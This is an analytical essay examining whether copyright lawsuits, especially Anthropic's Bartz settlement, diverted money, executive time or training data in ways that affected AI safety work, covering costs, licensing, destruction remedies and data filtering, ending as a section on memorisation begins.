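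Anyone who believes that copyright suits benefit safety by accident should be able to show that a tool built for copyright also helps with safety. A searchable index of everything in a training set might, but a filter that recognises passages from a list of known novels does not, because no such list exists for dangerous ideas.

The sceptics' claim is the easiest to refute, since one clear change in safety work that a company made in response to a copyright suit would count against it. It is also the hardest to prove, because the absence of any report may only mean that companies do not publish such changes.

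More than one of these effects could occur at once, and one could offset another. Suppose a dangerous model would arrive in 24 months without the suits, and the suits delay it by two months but also reduce the number of people doing safety work. If progress on safety is proportional to the person-months spent on it, a staff cut of 2/26, or about 8 percent, cancels the whole benefit of the delay. With a larger cut, safety research would be less advanced when the model arrived than it would have been without the suits, despite the delay.

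## What the suits cost in money and management time

Copyright suits can crowd out safety work only by using resources that would otherwise have gone to it. Money is the easiest resource to check because Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026 in a Form S-1, the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. The filing covers the months before the Bartz settlement and the year after it.

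### The settlement against Anthropic's accounts

In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay the authors $1.5 billion. Its revenue that quarter was $1,382 million. A year later, quarterly revenue was $16,956 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The settlement equaled about 100 days of revenue when Anthropic signed it and about eight days of revenue a year later.

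| Measure | Amount | Settlement as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | 109% |
| Cash used by operations, first half of 2025 | $1.5 billion | 100% |
| Funding round of September 2025 | $13 billion | 12% |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | 9% |
| Cash and short-term investments, 2026 | $122 billion | 1.2% |
| Spending commitments, autumn 2026 | $895.4 billion | 0.2% |

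The settlement is about 1 percent of the money available to Anthropic, by any of three published figures. The figures differ partly because they count different things. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives $146.6 billion, including a credit line. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the money on hand at $131 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

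In the third quarter of 2026 alone, two other items in Anthropic's accounts were each larger than the whole Bartz settlement. The company spent $5.0 billion on computing power rented under short-term deals, which cost it much more than its long-term contracts. It also recorded $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations.

Anthropic's finances were much tighter in 2025. Tully calculates that in the last quarter of that year the company earned only about two-thirds of what it spent on computing infrastructure. If the settlement strained any budget, it probably did so then.

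### When a one-off payment changes a budget

A company deciding whether to hire ten more safety researchers compares their cost with what they would contribute, and a settlement changes neither. Anthropic owes the authors $1.5 billion whether or not it makes the hires, so if they were worth making before the deal, they were still worth making after it. A charge that rises with an activity, such as a fee for every book used in training, would give a developer a reason to do less of it.

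This reasoning doesn't hold when a company can't raise enough cash. Suppose a developer has $4 billion and wants to spend $2 billion on computing, $1.5 billion on products and $0.5 billion on safety. A legal bill of $1.5 billion leaves it with $2.5 billion. Safety keeps its full budget and products get nothing if managers rank safety second, after computing, but safety gets nothing if they rank it last. Legal bills therefore crowd out safety spending only when cash is short and managers give safety a low priority.

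A company that investors like can sell shares to pay for a settlement. At Anthropic's September 2025 valuation of $183 billion, selling another $1.5 billion of shares to cover its settlement would have diluted its existing owners by about 0.8 percent, and no department would have had to shrink.

A company whose founders see safety partly as a cause, however, may fund some safety work at the expense of profit. Like a household that gives less to charity after a large unexpected bill, it may cut this spending even if it can still borrow. But a loss of 0.8 percent of the company's value should lead to only a small cut.

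Real companies don't always follow the theory. In *Cash Flow and Investment* (1997), the economist Owen Lamont studied oil companies after the price of oil collapsed in 1986. Many owned subsidiaries in other industries, whose prospects did not depend on oil. The companies still cut investment in those subsidiaries, compared with other firms in the same industries. The crowding-out view predicts that losses elsewhere in a company will affect safety teams in the same way.

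Olivier Blanchard, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer studied the reverse case in *What Do Firms Do with Cash Windfalls?* (1994), examining eleven companies that had received large sums, typically from lawsuits, without any improvement in their investment opportunities. Managers tended to keep the money in the company rather than return it to shareholders. If an unexpected gain can expand budgets, an unexpected bill might shrink them.

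Eleven companies is a small sample, though, and the fall in the oil price reduced the oil companies' income for years. Anthropic owed a fixed sum and its income was growing fast, so the effect on it was probably much weaker.

### Whether Anthropic was short of cash

Anthropic was losing money when the authors' lawsuit became a financial threat. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had an operating loss of $2.1 billion in the first half of 2025 and used $1.5 billion in cash in its operations. In March 2025 it had raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion. The maximum damages for the works eventually covered by the settlement were $72.4 billion, which was more than that valuation.

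The lawsuits do not seem to have deterred investors. The Obsolete newsletter article *Anthropic Faces Potentially “Business-Ending” Copyright Lawsuit* noted that Alsup had certified the class a day after Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was seeking money at a valuation that might exceed $100 billion. Anthropic announced on 2 September that it had raised $13 billion. It had already signed the term sheet with the authors, but the parties did not file the $1.5 billion settlement in court until three days after the announcement.

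The payment schedule further reduced the burden. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), a software company's analysis that draws on court records, reports that Anthropic paid $450 million on 19 August 2026. Another $450 million is due by 25 September 2027, or within 30 days of a "qualifying funding event" if that comes sooner. So at most $600 million of the principal was due before August 2026. By then Anthropic had raised a further $95 billion in two funding rounds, so it had plenty of cash when the larger instalments came due.

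If the lawsuit constrained Anthropic's spending, it most likely did so in the six weeks or so between class certification on 17 July 2025 and the end of August. Managers then faced a trial in December, potential damages larger than the company's last valuation and a funding round that had not closed. They might have put off hiring, including for safety teams. No source cited here reports that they did, and a six-week pause would have delayed safety work more than it reduced it.

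Smaller companies can fare much worse. Ross Intelligence, the start-up that Thomson Reuters sued over its legal search tool, closed in early 2021, years before any ruling on fair use. It said the lawsuit had left it unable to raise money. Google and Meta, by contrast, earn enough from advertising to absorb a settlement on the scale of Bartz. Lawsuits are most likely to crowd out other work at developers with large legal risks and no steady source of funds, a description that fit Anthropic better in mid-2025 than it does now.

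### Insurance and investors' money

Most companies insure against lawsuits, paying a regular premium instead of bearing a rare large loss, but AI developers have found this difficult. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that insurers were reluctant to offer OpenAI and Anthropic full cover for the claims they faced, and that both companies were considering using investors' money to pay for settlements. Some of the newspaper's sources said OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, while another said the figure was much lower. Cover of $300 million would have paid for a fifth of Anthropic's settlement in the Bartz case.

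An unprofitable company pays for nearly everything with investors' money, including its safety researchers, so paying for lawsuits that way is not alarming in itself. The effect depends on whether investors replace the money spent on lawsuits. Anthropic's investors replaced it many times over, but investors might not do so if several developers lost large cases in the same year, or if enthusiasm for AI faded.

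Anthropic has warned that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company without that cover would bear more of the cost itself, which gives it a financial reason to prevent such an incident. Losing copyright cover, by contrast, gives it a reason to be careful about where it gets its data.

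### Claims that are still open

The reasoning about one-off payments applies less well if the payments recur. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that courts have not authoritatively resolved how some copyright doctrines apply to the training of AI models. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) describes the passage as a good-faith defence of fair use combined with a warning about liability. The prospectus contains about 94 pages of warnings, on subjects from large customers to the end of humanity. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves if investors later sue, so the inclusion of this one is weak evidence of how worried the managers are.

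Music publishers have brought the largest known claims. By September 2026 Anthropic faced five music copyright suits, according to Hong (2026), in *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft*:

- Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued in October 2023 over about 500 works.
- The same publishers sued again in January 2026 over more than 20,000 works, seeking more than $3 billion.
- BMG and Round Hill Music each sued during 2026, with different lawyers.
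- Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sued on 28 August 2026 over "thousands if not tens of thousands" of songs.

The first suit is the furthest along. In March 2026 the publishers asked for a ruling that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training its Claude models on them and in Claude's answers (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). At the maximum of $150,000 per song, Anthropic would owe about $75 million. That is a small financial threat, but a ruling on training or on outputs could strengthen the bigger claims.

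In a statement quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*, the publishers said that the second suit may be the largest US copyright case that is not a class action. Anthropic has asked the court to dismiss it, and Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive* reports that the publishers called its arguments "thin challenges". AllMind counts 21,231 works in the amended complaint. Damages for that many works would be $3.18 billion at the maximum, $16 million at the ordinary minimum of $750 per work, or $66 million, less than half a day of Anthropic's recent revenue, at the Bartz rate of about $3,109 per work.

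The outcome will probably depend more on wilfulness and bargaining power than on the number of songs. A few large publishers who have already hired lawyers can hold out longer than hundreds of thousands of scattered authors. The publishers can also use the claims about Claude's answers as leverage.

Sony and Warner Chappell ask for up to $150,000 per song and up to $25,000 for each time Anthropic allegedly removed copyright information from a work. At the maximum, damages for every 10,000 songs would equal the $1.5 billion Bartz settlement. The publishers argue in their complaint that the settlement was too small to deter a company seeking a valuation of $2 trillion. Anthropic replied that this was the third suit from the same lawyers and that it recycled allegations already before the courts.

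Some authors who left the Bartz class are also suing. In a statement carried by Eagle Country, a local news site, a lawyer for about 100 of them said investors deserved to know whether "unresolved copyright exposure" weighed on Anthropic's valuation. The 1,802 works that owners validly withdrew from the settlement would cost Anthropic at most $270 million.

Much of this new litigation concerns past conduct, as Bartz did. The Sony complaint, for example, alleges downloads from the same two pirate libraries. The claims about Claude's answers differ because the company can still change what Claude produces, and engineers would have to do that work.

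### Lawyers' fees

The authors' lawyers in Bartz are paid from the $1.5 billion settlement, so their fees do not add to Anthropic's bill, but Anthropic also has to pay its own lawyers. The New York Times's spending as a plaintiff gives a rough idea of what a large AI copyright case costs. Its quarterly results list AI litigation costs separately, and they came to $10.8 million in 2024 and $4.4 million in the first quarter of 2025.

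A defendant may well spend more than the Times because it has to search and hand over far more material. But a developer fighting ten cases at the newspaper's early 2025 rate would pay about $176 million a year. That equaled 12 days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and roughly one day's revenue a year later.

Unlike a settlement, legal fees recur, so finance departments plan for them. They could still reduce safety work if legal and safety teams shared a budget, perhaps under a heading such as risk or policy, because overspending on copyright would then require cuts elsewhere in that budget. Whether any frontier developer budgets this way is important to the crowding-out view, but the financial totals don't show it.

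### Executives' time

The argument that lawsuits crowd out safety work is stronger for senior managers' time than for cash, because a company like Anthropic can raise more money from investors but cannot replace the time Dario Amodei spends on a lawsuit.

Depositions, in which a witness answers the other side's questions under oath before trial, are the most visible demand on managers' time. US federal rules limit each deposition to one day of seven hours and each side to ten depositions, unless the judge allows more or the parties agree to more. Very senior people cannot always avoid them. In September 2024, a judge in the authors' case against Meta ordered its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to give a deposition over the company's objections.

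If each witness needs four days to prepare for one day of questions, ten witnesses would lose 50 working days in total. Anthropic had 5,300 employees in September 2026, who together work more than a million days a year, so the loss is negligible for the company as a whole. It matters only if the witnesses are also essential to safety work. Such a witness might be a chief executive who decides whether to release a risky model, or an engineer who knows the training data.

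Unlike most of these suits, the Sony and Warner Chappell suit names Amodei and his co-founder Benjamin Mann as defendants. Both had appeared in Alsup's account of how the company got its pirated books. An executive who is only a witness can leave most of a case to the company's lawyers, but a defendant has a personal stake in how it is argued and settled. He may need his own lawyer, and his interests may differ from the company's. Companies often pay executives' legal costs in such cases, but the executives still lose time to them.

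The suit arrived while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and fighting the Pentagon, which had designated it a national security risk after it refused to allow every lawful use of its models. An appeal court upheld the designation in September. In June, a government order had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from all customers for 18 days. Each of these probably took more of Amodei's attention than a music case at its earliest stage.

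Safety also needed more attention than usual from Amodei and other senior managers in the autumn of 2026. According to Rijo, Anthropic warned in its prospectus, as amended in November, that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. But if Amodei had neglected a safety decision that autumn, an outsider would have found it very hard to show that he had been distracted by the songwriters' suit rather than by the share sale or the Pentagon.

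### Evidence from patent suits

Economists have studied the effect of lawsuits on research more closely for patents than for copyright. The best-known work is *Patent Trolls* (2019) by Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Scott Kominers, which examines non-practising entities, companies that make money by suing over patents they own but sell no products. These companies tended to sue businesses with a lot of cash, even if the cash came from a division unrelated to the patent.

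Cohen and colleagues studied how patent suits affected research by comparing businesses that had settled or lost with businesses whose cases had been dismissed. This is better than a comparison with businesses that were never sued, because patent owners choose whom to sue. The businesses that had to pay did substantially less research afterwards. In an early version of the study, the difference in research spending averaged more than $200 million per company.

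This is the best statistical support for crowding out, because most of these businesses had money to spare. If the suits were only one-off payments, the businesses should have carried on as before. They may have cut back because a business that has paid once expects more suits, and each new product gives patent owners another target. In that case the suits acted like a tax on future research as well as taking cash.

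That explanation makes the result harder to apply to safety. A safety test gives copyright owners no new target, so the threat of suits would not discourage it in the same way. The threat would discourage collecting data and perhaps training larger models. The patent study also counts everything a business develops as "research", and for an AI developer most of that would be work on more capable models. A general cut in research could therefore reduce both the danger and the work of preventing it.

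The comparison also has a weakness, because businesses that settle may differ from those whose cases judges dismiss. Those that settle may have copied more or already been in trouble, for example, so some of the later fall in their research might have happened without the suits.

### Safety budgets

A direct test would track how many people and how much computing power Anthropic gave to safety work each quarter, starting well before July 2025. A dip after class certification that ended once the September funding arrived would be good evidence of a cash squeeze. Revenue and total headcount are not enough to detect such a dip, because a company can grow quickly while moving people out of safety work.

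The company's growth would make even good figures hard to interpret. A hypothetical developer might spend $100 million on safety in a quarter when its revenue was $1.4 billion, and $500 million in a quarter a year later when its revenue was $17 billion. Its safety budget would have grown fivefold while falling from about 7 percent of revenue to 3 percent. People could cite the lower percentage as evidence that the lawsuits had crowded out safety spending, or the higher dollar amount as evidence that they hadn't, but they couldn't determine the lawsuits' effect from either figure.

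OpenAI gave a rare public figure for safety resources in July 2023, when it promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a new team working on the control of AI systems smarter than people. Fortune later reported that the team never received that share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. The team broke up in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had jointly led it, said on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which points to commercial pressure as the cause rather than the lawsuit the New York Times had filed five months earlier.

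Anthropic has a commercial reason not to cut safety work too visibly. According to Nolan, its prospectus says that many employees joined because of its safety mission, and warns that morale could fall and people could leave if they felt the company was not living up to it. Replacing senior researchers could cost more than a cut would save. Mowshowitz is less reassured by the document and thinks it plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. But a prospectus is written to sell shares, and his reading concerns what Anthropic wants investors to believe, not how it divides its budget.

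## How the suits changed training data, and whether they slowed development

Copyright liability affects where developers get their text more directly than it affects any other part of their work. Since 2021, developers have moved from pirated books to bought ones, signed licences for material they used to scrape, and trained more on text generated by other models. Lawsuits explain some of this, but competition and a shortage of good text would have caused much of it anyway.

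### From pirated books to scanned ones

The best evidence that legal risk changed a developer's data comes from Anthropic's files. Judge Alsup wrote in his fair use order that the company became convinced that books were the most cost-effective way to build a world-class model, but also became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated copies "for legal reasons". It asked Tom Turvey to get "all the books in the world" when it hired him in February 2024.

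The authors sued Anthropic six months after that, so their suit can't have started the change. But other authors had already sued OpenAI and Meta in 2023, and those cases probably made the legal risk look more real. The law was the same in 2021, when Anthropic downloaded the files anyway. Competition is a poor explanation, because buying and scanning paper books takes money and time and yields much the same text as the free files. A company that cared only about keeping up with its rivals would have gone on using those files.

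A developer can replace most pirated books for a small fraction of what Anthropic paid to settle, although some titles are hard to find on paper. The plaintiffs' *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026) quotes a remark by Alsup that damages might have been as low as "$1 or $5 or $10" per book, since Anthropic could lawfully have bought second-hand copies and scanned them. If buying and scanning a copy cost $10, replacing the 482,460 works on the settlement list would have cost less than $5 million, and replacing all seven million pirated files, duplicates included, about $70 million.

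According to Judge Chhabria's ruling, Meta tried to license books, learned that publishers generally did not hold the rights it needed, and then turned to shadow libraries. The National Law Review reported in 2026 that the case was still in pleading and discovery, so no court has yet awarded damages for Meta's downloads.

### Licensing deals

EFF describes developers as making as many licensing deals as possible "to stave off future litigation", and names Reddit and the Wall Street Journal among the sellers. The Reddit deal fits that description less well than some others. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year. Reddit's users own the copyright in most of what they post, so Google was mainly buying a reliable, up-to-date feed that the site could otherwise have cut off, and it would have wanted that feed even if nobody had sued.

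The distinction also matters in court. In October 2026, the law professor Matthew Sag filed a brief supporting fair use in the OpenAI cases. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, he argues that licences which grant access or avoid litigation do not establish a broader market for training rights. If he is right, copyright owners can't use those deals as proof that unlicensed training costs them sales. The distinction also gives a way to measure the suits' effect, because if OpenAI won completely, developers would still have a reason to renew deals that give them access but little reason to renew those made to avoid litigation.

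The dates of OpenAI's licensing deals don't establish whether lawsuits prompted them. OpenAI licensed the Associated Press's archive in July 2023, five months before the New York Times sued. Its much larger agreement with News Corp followed in May 2024, and the Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, valued it at more than $250 million over five years. By then OpenAI faced a lawsuit from a newspaper, but it also had more money and a product that needed current news to answer questions.

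Legal pressure doesn't always lead to licences. In spring 2024 Turvey wrote to major publishers about licensing their books for training, but according to Alsup's order he let the conversations lapse. Anthropic bought used copies without needing permission, and Alsup later held that training on them was fair use. His ruling reduced the need for book licences, shortly before the settlement raised the cost of piracy. Ropes & Gray still expected the settlement to speed up licensing. The law firm added that developers who had not pirated anything could negotiate ordinary market royalties instead of sums based on statutory damages.

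### Opt-outs and synthetic text

A website can ask automated crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. In August 2023 OpenAI published the name of its crawler so that sites could refuse it, and many did. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, examined C4, a widely used collection of web text. Within a year, websites had fully restricted about 5 percent of its text and more than 28 percent of its most actively maintained sources.

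American lawsuits probably had little to do with the European rules that give machine-readable refusals legal force. A 2019 directive allows commercial developers to mine text unless the owner has reserved the right. The EU's AI Act builds on that directive, and its copyright provision applies regardless of where the company trained its model, as Roberts (2026) notes in *Disgorgement & Destruction*. Publishers also had commercial reasons to block crawlers, such as keeping readers on their own pages and being able to sell access to their text. The suits may have made more publishers aware that they could refuse. A refusal doesn't affect text that a developer has already copied, and a crawler can ignore it.

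The lawsuits did even less to bring about the use of synthetic text, which one model writes to train another. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Microsoft researchers trained a small programming model partly on textbook passages and exercises written by an OpenAI model, because ordinary code from the web was poor material for learning to program. The paper came out in June 2023, about a week before authors first sued OpenAI. Developers also needed another source of text whatever the courts decided. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that they would use up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032 if their use of data kept growing.

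Copyright adds a modest reason to use synthetic text, since a model trained on a paraphrase is less likely to repeat the original. But a developer still has to train the model that writes the paraphrases, and if that model learned from pirated novels, its training raises the same legal question.

### What Anthropic has to destroy

The Bartz settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the original files from LibGen and PiLiMi, along with all copies derived from them, and to certify in writing that it has done so. The requirement covers only these two collections, not Books3 (the smaller pirated set), the books the company bought and scanned, or its models.

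One class member asked the court to order the deletion of Anthropic's models, and another asked it to stop the company from training on scanned books. The US District Court for the Northern District of California overruled both objections because they went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it. The court also cited Anthropic's statement that it had kept both collections out of its commercial models. No trial tested that statement, but if it is accurate, destroying the files does not change those models.

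The lawyers' motion for final approval gives Anthropic 30 days from final judgment to destroy the files, or until any other duty to preserve them ends. A company in litigation has to keep relevant evidence, so the newer suits over downloads from the same two libraries could require Anthropic to keep the files for years.

### Whether a court could order a model destroyed

Section 503 of the US Copyright Act lets a court impound infringing copies while a case is pending and order their destruction at the end. It also covers "plates, molds, matrices, masters, tapes, film negatives, or other articles" used to make such copies. A plaintiff who wanted a model destroyed would have to show that its weights, the numbers set during training, fall into one of those categories.

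Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argue that a memorised work in a model's weights is a copy like any other. Their example is *Only a Poor Old Man*, an Uncle Scrooge comic. They see no principled reason to treat weights differently from other ways of encoding a picture in a file. They also consider the objection that section 503 lists copies separately from the articles used to reproduce them, so a model might be more like a printing plate than a book. The difference may not matter much to a plaintiff seeking destruction, because a court can order either destroyed.

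Lemley and Cooper write in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (2026) that no US court has yet addressed whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on, although courts have rejected the broader claim that a model is a derivative work simply because of its training data. They expect judges to take a functional approach and find a copy only where the work is easy to extract. A model could then contain a copy of one famous novel but not of the other books it was trained on. Lemley has represented defendants in several of these cases, including Anthropic and Meta, but he had no clients as of July 2026.

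Lemley and Cooper think that if a model is a copy, a court can presumably order it destroyed. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), an earlier study of copyright at each stage of building and using a model, contrasts destruction with a permanent injunction, under which a developer could keep the weights in storage until the law changed or the owners agreed to a licence. Destruction is irreversible and means, in the paper's words, "throwing away all of the compute used to train the model". *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) concludes that damages and destruction orders could threaten developers' existence if their models turn out to have memorised a great many books.

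No US court has ordered a developer to destroy a generative model for infringing copyright. The simplest reason is that no plaintiff has won a final judgment over training one. The Bartz plaintiffs settled, Meta won its ruling on training, and the cases against OpenAI are undecided. Thomson Reuters asked for Ross Intelligence's model to be destroyed, and the Third Circuit has now ruled against Ross (Law360, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*). But the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, and Ross closed long ago, so an order against its model would show little about how a judge would treat a widely used product.

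Judges also have discretion to refuse to order a model's destruction. In *How to Think About Remedies in the Generative AI Copyright Cases*, Samuelson (2024) found a request for destruction in four of the 16 complaints on file in February 2024. The New York Times went furthest, asking for the destruction of all GPT and other language models that incorporate its work. In deciding whether to refuse such an order, a judge could weigh the lawful material in the training set, the money invested in the model and the harm to the public. Those considerations would matter a great deal for a model that hundreds of millions of people use. Samuelson adds that courts have so far declined to treat a product as tainted merely because someone infringed copyright in preparing it.

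The claim that a model contains copies of books is the most dangerous to a developer's models, but it is among the hardest for hundreds of thousands of authors to bring together. The Bartz authors got their leverage from a class action, in which a court could decide for everyone at once whether Anthropic had downloaded a file. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* found that memorisation varies between models, between books and even within a single book, so a court would have to test each novel to decide whether a model contains it.

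Plaintiffs have had trouble winning even milder orders. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee refused the music publishers' request for a preliminary injunction against Anthropic, partly because the injunction's scope was vague. The lawyer Su Li had earlier discussed machine unlearning, the removal of particular material from a trained model, as a possible remedy. Li argues in *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement* that the obstacle is a lack of clear and manageable terms for a court to impose, not technical infeasibility. Lemley and Cooper are less optimistic about the engineering and write that "there's in fact nothing simple" about unlearning. If they are right, a judge can't easily order a partial remedy instead of the destruction of the whole model.

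The nearest American precedents come from privacy and consumer protection. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces how litigants went from demanding that companies delete unlawful data to demanding that they destroy what they had built with it. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete the algorithms it had derived from Facebook users' data. In 2022 it pursued Weight Watchers over an app that had collected children's health details. Roberts explains that a 2021 Supreme Court ruling had ended the agency's power to recover wrongful profits under the provision it usually relied on, which made ordering companies to destroy algorithms more attractive. Texas sought the same remedy against Meta over facial recognition, then settled for $1.4 billion without it.

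These systems all cost far less to build than a frontier model, and Texas's choice resembles what happened in Bartz. Plaintiffs can threaten to have a model destroyed to get a larger settlement, even if they don't want it destroyed.

### Whether source records help remove dangerous text

Ropes & Gray advises developers to keep detailed records of where their data came from. Such records might help safety, and the easiest way to test this is to check whether they help developers remove text about dangerous biology before training.

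O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch to see whether this works. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, and learned from about 550 billion tokens. The researchers trained some models on unfiltered text and others on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. To find these documents, they searched the text for blocklisted terms, then used a classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise dangerous material, to determine which of the flagged documents to drop.

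The researchers next tried to put the missing knowledge back by training the filtered models further on text about biological threats, as a malicious user could do with a downloaded model. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards added after training had mostly failed within a few dozen steps in earlier work. They outlasted the models the team compared them with by more than a factor of ten and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool.

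These were small models, and the tests measured knowledge as a proxy for the ability to make a weapon. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. Still, Anthropic also reported in August 2025 that filtering out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons cut a model's accuracy on harmful questions by 33 percent relative to a random baseline, with little effect on useful abilities.

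Both teams had to judge each document's content, so copyright records would have supplied very little of what either experiment needed. To make the Bartz works list, for example, the authors' side spent thousands of hours matching downloaded files to ISBNs, registrations and owners. The list identifies a virology textbook and its publisher, but not the chapter that explains how to make a virus spread more easily. Most web pages have no ISBN or registration.

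Training data records become more useful once someone has identified a dangerous source. Ropes & Gray expects plaintiffs in later cases to demand that developers identify, segregate and destroy infringing data, including datasets derived from it. Suppose a journal withdraws a paper because it describes a hazardous method in too much detail. A developer that can trace every dataset derived from a pirated novel could use the same system to find each copy of the paper, keep it out of the next training run and list the existing models trained on it. The system would speed up removal, but a biologist would still have to recognize the hazard.

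Buying training data lawfully could even give developers more dangerous material to filter out. Scientific publishers sell technical text that is valuable to developers because it is accurate and well edited, and some of it could be useful to someone making a weapon for the same reason. In May 2024 Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced a data deal with Microsoft that included an initial fee of $10 million.

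### Looking for a slowdown

The clearest case of a copyright suit taking models out of service comes from music. Suno, a start-up whose software generates songs, settled with Warner Music Group in November 2025. It agreed to launch licensed models in 2026 and retire its existing ones at that point. A few companies control the recordings Suno depended on and could license them. But a language model's training data belongs to millions of owners, none of whom can license or withhold as large a share.

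There is no comparable public case at a frontier developer. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, both after the New York Times had sued it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, less than three weeks after Alsup certified the class and during the riskiest weeks of its case. According to the motion for final approval, the parties had taken 20 depositions by late August, and the witnesses included several Anthropic co-founders and the staff in charge of pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from its main body of text. Anthropic still released Claude Sonnet 4.5 four days after Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval.

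Release dates can rule out a long interruption but not a short delay, because companies plan models many months ahead and seldom explain why one is late. A developer that had postponed a model because of a lawsuit would also have good reason not to disclose it, since doing so would show other plaintiffs how much pressure they could apply.

Measurements of progress suggest that the suits did not slow development much, and Anthropic clearly sped up despite them. In November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The report estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

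The lawsuits may still have slowed development. If progress would have run at 2.2 times its earlier pace without them, and ran at 2.0 times with them, then they reduced the pace by about 9 percent, and METR would still have reported a doubling. The slower period includes the whole Bartz case, from complaint to preliminary approval of the settlement, so the end of the case could be one reason Anthropic later sped up. AI's help with the research, to which METR attributed most of the increase, is a better explanation, and Anthropic also had far more money by 2026. But authors or publishers have sued all the leading US developers, so there is no similar company without lawsuits to use as a comparison.

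The suits' effect on development would be easier to measure from particular decisions than from the overall pace. A developer could compare a model trained with a disputed set of books to one trained without it, and count the weeks its staff spent finding substitutes. If scanned copies restored the lost performance within a few months, the delay would be those few months. The low price of used books suggests that the suits slowed Anthropic only slightly, at least under the law as Alsup read it. A ruling that developers need permission for everything they train on would constrain them much more, but no US court has issued one against a frontier developer.

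### Whether lawful data favours the largest developers

Samuelson supported EFF's warning that licences entrench the richest developers, writing in 2024 that Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft might be able to afford substantial licences while many start-ups and non-profit developers probably could not. How true this is depends on which lawful route the courts leave open. In late 2024 HarperCollins offered its authors a three-year training licence worth $5,000 per title. Bloomberg identified the buyer as Microsoft. The table compares the cost of licensing one million books at that price with the cost of the alternatives.

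| Route | Price per book | Cost of a million books |
|---|---|---|
| Buying used copies and scanning them (assumed price) | $10 | $10 million |
| Paying at the Bartz rate after pirating them | $3,109 | $3.1 billion |
| Licensing at the HarperCollins price | $5,000 | $5 billion |

Anthropic could pay for the licences with about four weeks of its 2026 revenue, but hardly any start-up could afford them. A start-up that raises $100 million can afford to buy and scan the books, so Alsup's ruling lets small developers train on text that they could not afford under a licensing rule. However, the cost of computing already keeps most of them from competing at the frontier, whatever they pay for text.

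Sag argues in his brief that licensing content at the scale of the internet is impossible, which complicates the entrenchment argument. If he is right, Google would not simply win the market under a strict permission rule, because it could not find and pay every owner either. Companies with large stores of their own users' data would have an advantage, but legislators would probably face pressure to create a collective licence. The Authors Guild supports one, though Samuelson notes that no existing collecting society has permission from all the owners it would need. Fees set as a share of revenue would burden a small developer much less than a fee of $5,000 per title.

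If a model counts as a copy, every download may be a further copy, and Lemley and Cooper conclude that potential damages may be greater for developers who publish their models' weights than for companies that keep their models on their own servers. If fewer models were published, malicious users would have fewer to download and retrain, but outside researchers would also have less to study. O'Brien and colleagues, who came largely from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, needed hundreds of billions of tokens of unlicensed web text. If a rule had required permission for all such text, Anthropic could still have run its own filtering experiment, but O'Brien and colleagues probably could not have afforded theirs.

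## Output filters against copying and what they share with safety measures

A developer can train on a novel lawfully and still be liable if its model reproduces the novel for a user. Developers therefore check the model's output for copied text before it reaches the user. These checks are the closest thing to a safety measure that the copyright suits have encouraged, but they work differently from the filters that block help with weapons.

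### How researchers measure memorisation

Nobody can read a model's weights to see which books they contain, so researchers give the model the opening of a passage and check whether it continues word for word. Getting memorised text out this way is called extraction. Only a long match counts as evidence, because a model that writes fluent English will by chance produce short phrases from almost any novel. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the usual minimum as 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

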